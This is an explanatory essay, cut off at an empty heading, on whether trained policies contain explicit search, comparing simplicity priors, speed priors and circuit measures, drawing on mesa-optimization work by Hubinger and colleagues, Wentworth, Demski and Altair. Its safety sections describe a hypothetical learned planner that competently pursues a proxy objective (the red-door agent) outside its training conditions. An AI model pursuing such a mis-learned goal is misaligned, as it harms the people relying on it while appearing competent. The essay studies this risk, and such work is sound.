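# Simplicity priors, speed priors and whether learned policies contain explicit search

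## What does it mean for a learned policy to contain explicit search?

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs score well. When those outputs are actions, the trained network is a policy, a program that maps what a system has observed to its next action. A policy contains explicit search if it compares possible plans each time it acts. It may instead apply rules already worked out during training. AI safety researchers disagree about which of these training tends to produce. They disagree partly about program length, since a search routine can be a short way to write a complicated policy, and partly about running time, since search is slow and training limits how long a network may compute.

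Suppose there are a hundred mazes, each with a single route from entrance to exit and ten left-or-right forks along it. A searching policy receives a map of a maze, tries out routes on the map until it finds one that reaches the exit, and then walks that route. A table policy stores all hundred maps with the ten correct turns for each, so it looks up the map it receives and follows the listed turns. Both policies take the same steps in the same order on these hundred mazes, so an observer who sees only the walking cannot tell them apart.

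Walling off one corridor of a maze and opening another helps distinguish the two policies, because the searching policy finds the new route and the table policy walks into the new wall. But success in new mazes does not prove that a policy searches. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the example of the rule "stay against the left wall", which solves every maze without loops, including mazes the policy has never seen. Following the rule requires no map and no comparison of routes. It can fail in a maze with loops, because a walker may circle a detached block of wall and never reach the exit. A test can distinguish search from a good rule only where the rule fails, and an observer may not know where that is.

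Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act, cites Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats trained in a maze took shortcuts they had never walked. The shortcuts are good evidence that the rats had some kind of map rather than a memorized list of turns, but they don't show how the rats used the map to choose a path.

### The parts of a policy

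The searching policy has three parts. Its world model predicts what follows from an action, such as that a left turn at this fork leads into that corridor. Its goal is the outcome it uses to score plans, which in this case is standing at the exit. Its planner uses the world model and the goal to carry out the search. Altair uses nearly the same division, with "values" in place of the goal, as a working hypothesis about what makes a system an agent.

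A heuristic gives an action or an estimate directly, without comparing candidate plans. In a maze, keeping to the left wall is a heuristic that gives actions, and straight-line distance to the exit is one that gives an estimate. Planners use such estimates to decide which routes to examine first, so a policy that contains heuristics may also contain search.

The table policy needs little computation at run time because its answers were worked out beforehand. Amortization means doing most of the work of finding good actions once, in training. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, illustrates the tradeoff with chess. A program that searches the tree of possible moves needs only the rules and a lot of computation. A network that maps positions directly to moves must first train on millions of games, but then needs only one pass through the network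 per move. Many strong systems combine the methods. In AlphaGo, the Go program, a learned network suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is, and a planner uses this output to search.

Many programs can solve the same hundred mazes, so the mazes alone don't determine which program training will find. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training method prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well. It can be described as a prior over programs, which gives every possible program a weight before any data arrive. The data rule out the programs that get the mazes wrong, and the weights decide among the rest. A simplicity prior gives longer programs less weight, regardless of how fast they run. A speed prior also gives less weight to programs that take longer to finish. The two priors can rank the table policy and the searching policy differently, because the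 table policy grows with every maze added but answers almost immediately, while the searching policy stays the same length but has to work through each maze afresh.

### Two meanings of "search"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point for this debate. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The paper describes being an optimizer as "a property of its internal structure", so behaviour does not determine whether a system is one. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. A learned model that runs its own optimization process is called a mesa-optimizer.

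Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that people use "optimization" for two different things and that this definition covers only selection. A selection process can generate any option, gets direct feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only by the option it returns. A control process gets one path through the world. Every action counts toward the result, and earlier actions change what later ones can achieve. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a heat-seeking missile. The missile may use a simple world model to track its target but compute its steering from a formula, without comparing alternatives (Demski is not certain that real missiles work this way). A chess program is also a controller, because it cannot take back a move, but it picks each move by running a selection process internally. Every policy is a controller when viewed from outside, and the dispute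 over learned policies is about whether training also produces a selection process inside them.

In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov argued that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, does not favour inner search. He used "search" in Demski's selection sense, meaning a process that evaluates multiple candidates before returning the best, and is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates.

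Two days later, John Wentworth (johnswentworth) objected in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that people rarely plan like that. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store narrows the options step by step instead of listing whole trips and scoring them. The calendar is tight, so the planner first looks for a free hour. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so the hour should be late in the day. Shops are everywhere, so the choice of shop can wait. Each step rules out many plans at once. Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He stresses that this search is retargetable, meaning that the same process can be given a different goal.

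A thermostat meets neither definition. It compares a reading with a set temperature and switches the heating on or off, without weighing candidates. Turning the dial retargets it in a limited sense, but its goals can differ only in temperature, and its output is a switch position rather than a plan.

Whether a lookup table contains search is less clear. Reading off an entry involves no comparison of plans, so it is not search in Vendrov's sense. The table of a hundred mazes also takes no goal as input. But suppose a table for a town with 1,000 junctions stores a route for every ordered pair of start and destination, or 999,000 routes. This table takes in any destination and returns a plan, so it meets Wentworth's definition as written. He plainly does not intend that, since he expects trained systems to contain a reusable module that takes in an explicit objective. A definition based only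 on input and output will therefore include systems with no planner.

A*, the standard route-finding algorithm, counts as search in either sense. It keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly picks the one with the smallest sum of distance travelled and straight-line distance to the destination. If that route ends at the destination, A* stops. Otherwise, it extends the route by one step in each open direction. Walls and detours can only lengthen a journey, so the straight-line distance never overestimates the distance remaining, and A* therefore returns a shortest route. A* meets the narrower sense because it scores and compares many partial routes, even though, as Wentworth points out, it does not enumerate complete routes from Los Angeles to Seattle.

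Gauss-Jordan elimination counts as search under some of these definitions but not others. It solves systems of linear equations by adding and subtracting them. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, it adds the two to get 2x = 12, so x is 6 and y is 4, without trying any pairs of numbers. Vendrov thought it strange to call this search. Yet it works on any solvable system of linear equations, and if the equations describe which engine burns bring a spacecraft to a chosen position and speed, the same procedure works for any position and speed entered. Oliver Sourbut raised a similar case in a comment under Wentworth's post. Inverting a matrix to find a least-squares fit seems to satisfy the definition, unless "fairly broad" excludes it, but Sourbut would rather call it a powerful heuristic.

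From here on, "explicit search" has the narrower sense of a computation that generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and returns a good one. The candidates may be partial plans, as in A*, or may not look like plans at all. *Searching for Search* (2022) describes a chess player who considers the opponent's threats, because any successful plan has to deal with them. Here the candidates are threats, so someone who inspected a network for lists of possible moves could miss the search. Planning by constraints can also involve enumeration. Leon Lang, another commenter under Wentworth's post, pointed out that a program that shows only the shops open at six has presumably gone through a database of shops. Wentworth replied that trying out options is fine once a problem is small, and that most of the work is in making it small.

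The narrower sense suits arguments about running time, because comparing more candidates takes more computation. But under it, a policy that computed its plans by algebra would not count as containing search, even though it could still be given a new goal. Wentworth's wider sense is the relevant one for predicting what a system will do with its goal in an unfamiliar environment.

### From behaviour to structure

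In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked on the online forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* entry adds that this architecture usually involves some search procedure. In September 2022 Wentworth recast the question as a theorem that somebody might prove. It would show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process.

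Without further conditions, behaving like an agent does not imply having an agent's structure, since a table could list the actions of any well-behaved agent. Altair sketches how conditions might exclude the table. He would run every policy in a wide class of environments, keep those that perform well, and then discard any above a certain length. A full table needs a row for each possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so tables soon exceed the limit. The limit must still be loose enough to keep the agents. Another way is to enlarge the class of environments until the table lacks the rows it needs. He hopes that, as the runs get longer and the required performance rises, the remaining policies must have more and more of an agent's structure. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined "structure" or most of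 the other terms precisely enough for the statement to be true or false.

For world models there are actual theorems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a policy that takes in goals made of up to n sub-goals and succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy. They show that one can recover the environment's transition probabilities, the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, from the policy's choices alone. The method is to offer the policy a choice between two incompatible goals. Its action reveals which one is likelier to succeed, and enough such choices pin P down to within

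√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.071 for a perfect agent and at most 0.1 for an agent that may succeed only half as often as the best one. There is also a proof that an agent's choices may provide no information about P if the agent is optimal only at goals it must reach with its first action.

The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this line of work to agents that observe only part of their environment and perform well only on average, and derives that they need belief-like memory as well as a world model.

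These results partly answer Garrabrant's question, but they don't show that a policy contains a planner. The theorem of Richens and colleagues holds for any policy that performs well enough, whatever its architecture, including an astronomically large lookup table with a row for every goal and history. An outsider could extract a world model from such a table by querying it, even though the table would predict nothing when it acted. Competence at long tasks therefore shows that a policy contains the information in a world model, but leaves open whether the policy uses that information to search.

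The question matters for safety because a policy that searches can competently pursue the wrong objective outside its training conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so training cannot distinguish the two objectives. If the agent plans routes to red things, then in mazes with blue doors and some red objects it will navigate skilfully, pass the door and stop at a red object. A table policy would run into walls, which is an obvious and probably harmless failure. The planner's failure would look like competence, and in a more capable system it could do real damage. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that, with enough computing power, a planner's behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, whereas a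 learned mapping is limited by how far it generalizes.

The red-door agent is a thought experiment that links search to danger by assuming that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for such an objective. Demski doubts that it is necessary. In Demski's view, a learned controller with no selection inside it, more like a plant than a chess program, might still push the world hard in a direction nobody wanted, though it would do so without explicitly planning to turn on its makers.

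## How do simplicity priors and speed priors score a program?

A simplicity prior usually scores a behaviour by its description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. The theory deals with strings of symbols, but it also covers policies, because one can write a policy's behaviour as a string by listing its action for every possible observation in a fixed order.

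In *Algorithmic probability*, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) start from a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces this string with probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30, the same as any other string of that length. Yet anyone who saw the string would suspect a simple mechanism rather than a coin. The short program "print 1 a hundred times" produces it, while most strings of that length have no program much shorter than the string itself.

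### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based prior probabilities on this difference. He used a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and weighted a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make the machine print it. In the version that Hutter and colleagues describe, coin flips supply the program. The flips spell out any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so the probability that the machine prints a string x is

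m(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every program p that prints x and then halts.

No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, and running time has no effect on it.

If a 1,000-bit program and a 1,020-bit program both reproduce the training data exactly, a simplicity prior favours the shorter by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. Many longer programs may have the same output, and their weights add up. But Leonid Levin proved that m(x), the total weight of all programs that output x, is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one.

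Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, because that requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever halt. One can only approximate the prior from below by running more programs for longer.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that a program for one universal computer will run on another if it is preceded by a string that makes the second computer simulate the first. This string is the same for every program, so switching computers adds at most a constant to any description length. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) compares this constant to the length of a Python interpreter written in C++.

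Suppose a Python interpreter written in C++ takes 100,000 bits, and so does a C++ interpreter written in Python. If the shortest searching policy is a million bits shorter than the shortest policy without search when both are written in Python, it will be at least 800,000 bits shorter in C++. If it is only 1,000 bits shorter in Python, either policy could be the shorter one in C++.

The constant therefore matters most when the programs are short or nearly equal in length. This complicates arguments about planners, because a planner can be a short program. A*, for example, fits on a page of code. In a language with A* as a built-in command, a searching policy could call it with only a few bits, which would remove much of the planner's length from the policy's total. Whether search is "short" depends on the language, and for a trained network the nearest thing to a language is its architecture.

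### Adding running time to length

Levin's complexity, written Kt, adds the logarithm of running time to length:

Kt(x) is the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) over every program p that prints x, where t(p) is the number of steps p takes.

Doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as making the program one bit longer. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) rounds the logarithm of the running time up to a whole number, which doesn't change the idea.

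The logarithm comes from a method of running all programs at once. In phase i, the method runs every program of length ℓ up to i for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. These allowances double with each phase. A 3-bit program that needs 100 steps is stopped after 64 in phase 9 and finishes in phase 10. In general, a program that needs t steps finishes in phase i if ℓ + log₂ t is at most i, so Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the phase in which x first appears.

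Jürgen Schmidhuber built his speed prior of 2002 on these phases. Phase i has weight 2^−i, and within each phase a program that finishes has weight 2^−ℓ. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, a program's total weight comes to

2^(−2ℓ) / t.

Length counts twice here. A longer program gets fewer steps in each phase, so it finishes in a later phase with less weight, and then the factor 2^−ℓ reduces its weight again. Filan and colleagues propose a variant in which length counts once, so that a program's weight is

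2^−ℓ / t,

which is 2 to the power of minus its Levin score. They call the variant S_Kt.

The two speed priors trade length against time at different rates. A program that is one bit longer keeps the same weight under S_Kt if it runs twice as fast, but under Schmidhuber's original speed prior it has to run four times as fast. The original prior therefore penalizes slowness less relative to length. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) places Kolmogorov's and Levin's measures on a continuum with other measures that combine length and the logarithm of running time in different proportions.

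A slow program can outweigh a faster one until the output is very long. Suppose one program takes n² steps to print n symbols, and another is 20 bits longer but takes only n steps. Under S_Kt, the odds in favor of the shorter program are 2^20/n, so it has more weight until the output reaches about a million symbols. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the odds are 2^40/n, and the threshold is about a trillion symbols. More generally, if some program prints the first n symbols of an endless sequence in f(n) steps, the share of the weight on programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) approaches zero as n increases. Schmidhuber proved this for his prior, and Filan and colleagues later proved it for S_Kt.

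Penalizing programs for their running time in this way does little harm to prediction. Filan and colleagues show that when some program can compute a sequence in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length), a predictor based on S_Kt makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the length. A program that takes n³ steps to compute n symbols gets a time penalty of 3 log₂ n bits, which is about 60 bits for a million symbols. Schmidhuber's prior has the same guarantee for sequences without randomness, but when Filan and colleagues wrote, it was not yet known whether it does as well on random ones.

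Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable, but neither can be computed in polynomial time, even approximately. The proof is by contradiction. If a fast method existed, one could use it to build a sequence in which every symbol is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. This sequence would be quick to compute, so the predictor should make few errors on it, but it would get every symbol wrong. Practical training can at best resemble these priors.

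Running time also depends more on the choice of computer than length does. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, moving a program to a universal machine can multiply its running time t by a factor proportional to log t. For a program of 2^40 steps, a slowdown by a factor of 40 adds about five bits to its Levin score. But Bennett describes a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate t steps of another machine. On that machine, 2^40 steps become about 2^80, and the time term in the score rises from 40 bits to 80.

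### Four ways to charge for time

Allender's *The New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization* describes two alternatives to a logarithmic time penalty. The first, KT, adds the number of steps to the program's length. The program receives a position in the string and returns only the symbol at that position, so KT counts the steps for one answer at a time. This suits policies, which have to produce one action for each observation. The second alternative sets a fixed limit on the number of steps, and the steps a program uses within that limit don't affect its score.

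The fourth option replaces programs with circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which carries out one elementary operation once. It has no loops, so a routine that a program repeats a hundred times becomes a hundred copies in the circuit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which combines length and work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many operations must happen one after another.

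The table gives scores for two hypothetical programs that return the same action, and lower is better. The short program has 1,000 bits and tries 2^30 candidates at 2^10 steps each, which takes 2^40 steps (about 1.1 trillion). The long program has 1,020 bits and applies a heuristic that takes 2^10 steps (1,024). For the circuits, we assume that each step becomes one gate.

| Charge | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Better score |
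|---|---:|---:|---|
| Length alone (Solomonoff) | 1,000 | 1,020 | Slow |
| Length + log₂ time (Levin, S_Kt) | 1,040 | 1,030 | Fast |
| 2 × length + log₂ time (Schmidhuber) | 2,040 | 2,050 | Slow |
| Length + time (KT) | about 1.1 trillion | 2,044 | Fast |
| Length, with a limit of 2^20 steps | over the limit | 1,020 | Fast |
| Length, with a limit of 2^50 steps | 1,000 | 1,020 | Slow |
| Circuit size | about 1.1 trillion | 1,024 | Fast |
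| Circuit depth | about 1,054 | 1,024 | Fast, narrowly |

In the first three rows, each extra point halves a program's weight. S_Kt therefore favours the fast program by 1,024 to 1, and Schmidhuber's prior favours the slow one by the same odds. If the fast program is d bits longer and 2^s times as fast, S_Kt favours it when s is greater than d, and Schmidhuber's prior favours it when s is greater than 2d. Here d is 20 and s is 30, so the two priors disagree. So knowing only that a training method has "a speed prior" is not enough to tell which program it would favour.

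Both logarithmic penalties are mild. If the fast program had 5,000 bits instead of 1,020, its Levin score would be 5,010, and the slow program could take up to 2^4,010 steps and still score no worse. No physical computer could run for that long. A logarithmic penalty therefore matters mainly when programs are nearly equal in length or when one is extremely slow. The linear penalty would still favour the 5,000-bit program, with a score of 6,024 against a trillion, because it counts each step as much as one bit.

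The slow program also scores very differently on circuit size and circuit depth. Its candidates don't depend on one another, so a circuit can evaluate all 2^30 in parallel. It can then compare them in pairs, keep the better of each pair, and find the best in 30 rounds. This circuit needs about a trillion gates but is only about 30 gates deeper than the one for the heuristic. Parallel evaluation would reduce depth much less for a search in which each step depends on the result of the last.

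Of the measures Allender compares, KT is most closely related to the size of ordinary circuits. Levin's Kt corresponds to the size of circuits with special gates that can solve extremely hard problems in a single operation. The fixed-limit measure doesn't appear to track circuit size closely. If networks are penalized roughly by circuit size, Kt's logarithmic penalty on running time is probably the wrong model.

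### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

Penalising running time changes the ranking most when the only short programs for a behaviour are slow. Bennett's concept of logical depth describes this situation, and his example is the second million digits of pi. The digits look random, and he knew of no small, fast program for them, but a small program can produce them more slowly by computing pi, discarding the first million digits and printing the next million.

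To define depth, Bennett imagines a computer with a randomly typed program. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints x and halts, and let P_t(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. The string x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b.

This means almost all the weight behind x belongs to programs that run for longer than t steps. Suppose only two programs output x, with the lengths and running times in the table. When t is just below 2^40, only the long program has finished, and the ratio is 2^−1,020 / (2^−1,000 + 2^−1,020), slightly less than 2^−20. The string is therefore about a trillion steps deep, with 20 bits of confidence.

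A deep string has a short description, but no comparably short program produces it quickly. A random string is shallow, because a program that contains the string and prints it is fast and about as short as any other program that produces it. A string of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. Depth is hard to prove, and Bennett notes that nobody has proved it for the digits of pi.

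The action table of an optimal planner can be deep. For example, a table with a best move for every chess position has a short description, consisting of the rules of chess and an instruction to work backwards from finished games, but carrying out that instruction would take far more steps than any computer can perform. There may be a short, fast program for perfect chess that nobody has found, in which case the table is shallow.

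Some games do have such a program. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can write the heap sizes in binary and make a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column. If no such move exists, the position is lost against perfect play. This rule gives an optimal action almost at once, so the table for Nim is shallow even though exhaustive search would produce it too. The depth of the best behaviour depends on the task. When that behaviour is deep, a simplicity prior puts nearly all its weight on slow programs.

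### A simplicity prior with a time limit

The fixed limit can also be made into a prior, a third candidate beside the simplicity prior and the speed priors. A program of length ℓ has weight 2^−ℓ if it finishes within T steps and no weight if it doesn't. This is Bennett's P_t used for a different purpose. Programs of equal length that finish within the limit get the same weight, however many steps they take.

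A program's weight drops abruptly to zero when its running time exceeds the limit T. If T is one step less than 2^40, only the fast program in the table has any weight. If T is 2^40, the slow program is allowed and has a million times the fast program's weight. Filan and colleagues criticize a similar method, by Vladimir Vovk, because it requires an arbitrary choice of limits in advance and can't predict sequences that take longer to compute. S_Kt doesn't require this choice. The criticism is weaker when something outside the prior sets the limit, as a network's fixed number of layers may do.

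A time limit also avoids the halting problem, which makes Solomonoff's prior incomputable. To find the shortest program that prints x within T steps, one can run every program up to some length for T steps and discard those that haven't finished. This search is still impractical, because there are about 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey when efficient methods could find or recognize such short programs, and how estimates of time-limited description length could make versions of Solomonoff's method practical.

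They also point out that a familiar rule about adding description lengths can fail under a time limit. Without a limit, describing two things together takes about as many bits as describing one and then describing the other given the first, in either order. For example, two random 1,000-bit primes take about 2,000 bits to describe, and their product then takes almost no extra bits because multiplication is fast. Describing the product first also takes about 2,000 bits. Without a time limit, the primes then take almost no extra bits, because a short program can try every possible divisor. If the limit is too short for any known method of factoring, the description may have to include a good part of one prime, which adds hundreds of bits.

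The same can happen with a game's rules and its best strategy. With unlimited time, a program that contains the rules needs few extra bits to produce the strategy, because it can compute the strategy from the rules. Under a time limit, it may need thousands of extra bits for heuristics that the rules already imply.

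## Why might the shortest successful policy contain search?

A table policy grows with every situation it has to handle, so a preference for short programs may lead to search instead. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because some tasks demand complicated behaviour and training methods generally favour simple programs, training will tend to find a successful policy that compresses the behaviour. A policy can do this by using the task's general structure instead of storing the right answer to each input. Search is one way to use that structure, because a searching policy contains instructions for finding good actions and doesn't have to contain the actions themselves. If it can also work out at run time which features of its environment matter, it needs less built-in knowledge of them.

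Hubinger and colleagues expect search to shorten a policy most on tasks where the details vary widely but a single strategy works throughout. In chess, for example, looking ahead with the help of heuristics works in every position. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so there is little left for search to compress. Search is also unlikely to help a classifier trained on random noise, because noise has no structure to use.

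In the simplest example, a program receives a single maze and must output a path from start to finish. If the path is long and complicated, a list of its turns takes many bits, while a general method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. Strong enough pressure for short programs could therefore produce a policy that solves every maze, even though it trained on only one. This depends on the map arriving as input, so that it doesn't count towards the program's length. A program that also had to store the map would be no shorter if it searched, because the map contains at least as much information as the path.

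### When a table becomes longer than a planner

Suppose that each maze takes 20 moves to solve and each move has four options. There are 4^20, or 2^40, possible lists of moves, so storing one solution takes 40 bits. Suppose also that a planner takes 500 bits, including the rules of movement and a test for the exit. The table below leaves out the keys that a table policy needs to recognize each maze.

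| Number of mazes | Table policy (bits) | Searching policy (bits) | Odds under a simplicity prior |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 40 | 500 | 2^460 to 1 for the table |
| 12 | 480 | 500 | about a million to 1 for the table |
| 13 | 520 | 500 | about a million to 1 for search |
| 100 | 4,000 | 500 | 2^3,500 to 1 for search |

The planner is a shorter program than the table policy only when there are 13 or more mazes. With a single maze, it would be shorter only if the path took more than 250 moves, at two bits per move.

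The table policy also needs a key to identify each maze, which makes it longer, so search becomes the shorter policy at a smaller number of mazes. If the key is a 4-bit tag, the table policy needs 44 bits per maze, and search is shorter for 12 or more mazes. If the key is a 100-bit map of the maze, search is shorter for 4 or more. Patterns in the solutions can make the table policy shorter. A shortest path never turns straight back, so every move after the first has only three options. A solution then takes about 32 bits, and the table policy remains shorter for up to 15 mazes.

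Better compression could shrink the table further, but not below a minimum length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) calculates this minimum for any program that stores a separate representation of each input and output. A table with M distinct entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, takes at least M log₂ M bits. For 39 mazes with different solutions, M is 78 and the minimum is about 490 bits. For 40 mazes it is about 506. A 500-bit program that solves 40 such mazes therefore cannot be a lookup table. Harwood notes that this doesn't establish what the program does instead.

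### General-purpose parts

Wentworth restated the argument in 2022. In his version, a policy that has to be compact and handle many kinds of problems will use a few general parts where it can, instead of many specialized ones. He expects these parts to include search and general methods for making it efficient.

One reason is that planning problems contain smaller planning problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can look for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento. The policy can reuse its search routine for these shorter trips if the routine takes any start and destination as input, but not if Seattle is built in as the destination. Suppose a policy faces ten kinds of subproblem. Ten fixed-goal routines of 500 bits each would take 5,000 bits. A single routine that accepts a goal might take 600 bits, plus 20 bits for each of the ten places where the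 policy calls it, for a total of 800. Recursion is therefore a reason to expect search that can take different goals, while the original argument is only a reason to expect some kind of search, possibly with a fixed objective.

These savings could disappear if every new goal required new heuristics, but Wentworth gives two reasons to think otherwise. First, a short general method can generate heuristics by relaxing a problem. It ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the solution as a guide. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives straight-line distance. Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. On a map with coordinates, straight-line distance can guide the search for all 999,000 routes in the town with 1,000 junctions. Someone with little free time should likewise choose a free hour first, whether they are planning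 a meeting or a trip to the cinema.

Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent does not favour inner search, replied that these points made him much more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained systems. He thought recursion would favour search even more strongly, but only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. He still rejected the compactness argument for current machine learning, because it assumes that training favours short descriptions, which he doubted.

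Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, made an argument that doesn't depend on length. Agents in the real world often meet problems unlike any they have seen, so they cannot have memorized the answers. If training keeps presenting new problems, lookup tables fail on the training data, and the prior only affects which of the policies that generalize is selected.

### An upper bound on length

The compression argument rests on an inequality between description lengths:

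length(policy) ≤ length(world model) + length(goal) + length(planner) + a constant.

The bound holds because the shortest programs for the three parts can be joined into one program for the policy, with added instructions that pass the world model and the goal to the planner and output the action it chooses. The policy's shortest program cannot be longer than this combined program. The constant covers the added instructions. If the world model takes 10,000 bits, the goal 100, the planner 500 and the instructions 50, the policy's shortest program is at most 10,650 bits long, even if the policy acts well in billions of situations.

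Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the same reasoning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* to study whether an observer can infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They divide a policy into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. A short program can apply the planner to the reward function, so the policy can be at most slightly more complex than the pair.

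The inequality shows only that the shortest successful policy is no longer than a certain policy that searches. It doesn't show that the shortest policy contains a world model, a goal and a planner, because a program without these parts may be shorter still. Ruling this out would require showing that every shorter program fails, and there is no general method for doing so.

Even a program with a planner and a goal may have them in name only. Armstrong and Mindermann construct a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, and combine it with a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This program technically contains explicit search, because it compares candidate actions and returns the best. But the reward function already contains all the policy's choices, so the comparison is redundant. Armstrong and Mindermann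 argue that such degenerate pairs are among the shortest that reproduce a given policy. They also point out that negating the rewards and having the planner minimise them leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little length. A short description therefore doesn't settle which goal a policy has, even when the policy contains a planner.

An agent's world model and planner may also be hard to separate. In a comment under Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Alex Flint described an agent that starts with a plan and repeatedly samples several world models. It scores each model against the modelling objective and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to models with better scores. Flint argued that this agent would eventually reach the same plan as one that models the world first and then plans, though it would generally need more computation.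 The agent never stores a single best world model, and someone with only its machine code might struggle to identify the planner.

The world model also sets an approximate lower bound on the policy's length. Richens and colleagues' theorem uses a short procedure to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from a general policy's choices. Combining the procedure with the policy gives a program that prints the estimates. Because the procedure is short, the policy cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of those estimates. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to policies that choose actions at random, provided that they succeed more than half as often as the best possible policy. Neither theorem shows how to recover a planner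 from the policy. The policy's remaining bits could encode heuristics instead, and how much this matters depends on the size of the world model relative to the planner.

### A rule shorter than search

Altair's rule "stay against the left wall" shows that the shortest successful policy need not contain search. In a maze without loops, the walker turns left where possible, otherwise goes straight on, otherwise turns right, and turns back at a dead end. Suppose this rule takes 50 bits. With the lengths used earlier, the searching policy takes 500 bits and the table policy for a hundred loop-free mazes takes 4,000. A simplicity prior gives the searching policy more weight than the table, but it gives the wall-follower 2^450 times as much weight as the searching policy. The wall-follower is a compressed policy that uses the general structure of the task, as the compression argument predicts,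 but it never compares plans.

Whether the shortest successful policy contains search depends on how the task defines success. A wall-follower walks into dead ends and out again, so it may need far more than 20 moves to reach the exit of a maze. If the task requires the direct path, a program can trace the wall-follower's route on a map and delete the dead ends before moving. That program explores corridors and discards the ones that fail, which is a form of depth-first search, a standard planning method. It uses nearly the same rule as the wall-follower, but running the rule on a map before moving can turn a heuristic into explicit search.

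The usual reply is that diverse environments defeat rules like wall-following. In a talk, *What structure is and why it matters* (2024), Altair says that an algorithm that solved every maze would be impressive but wouldn't have to be an agent, so a theorem about agents needs a much richer class of environments. Adding mazes with loops is enough to defeat the wall-follower. But a walker who marks the passages already used can solve those mazes, also without comparing plans, so the environments have to differ in more than the arrangement of their walls.

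Suppose each kind of environment needs its own 50-bit rule, while a single 500-bit planner that uses search works in all of them. With more than ten kinds of environment, the planner is shorter than the set of rules. This comparison leaves out the world models that the planner would need, which could be much longer than the rules. It also assumes that no rule works in several kinds of environment. If some rules do, diversity favours search less.

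For some tasks, a short rule that works without search seems very unlikely. A commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of the paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, proposed a game that starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, the player adds either A or B to the string, and the game replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string of fixed length. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1. A searching policy needs only the hash function and an instruction to try sequences of moves until one wins, which takes about two attempts on average. A rule that chose moves without trying them would have to exploit a pattern in the hash function, and cryptographers design such functions to have no usable patterns. The commenter was replying to someone who had said that heuristics were enough for any level of performance.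 That person accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to define these.

### A toy model of diversity

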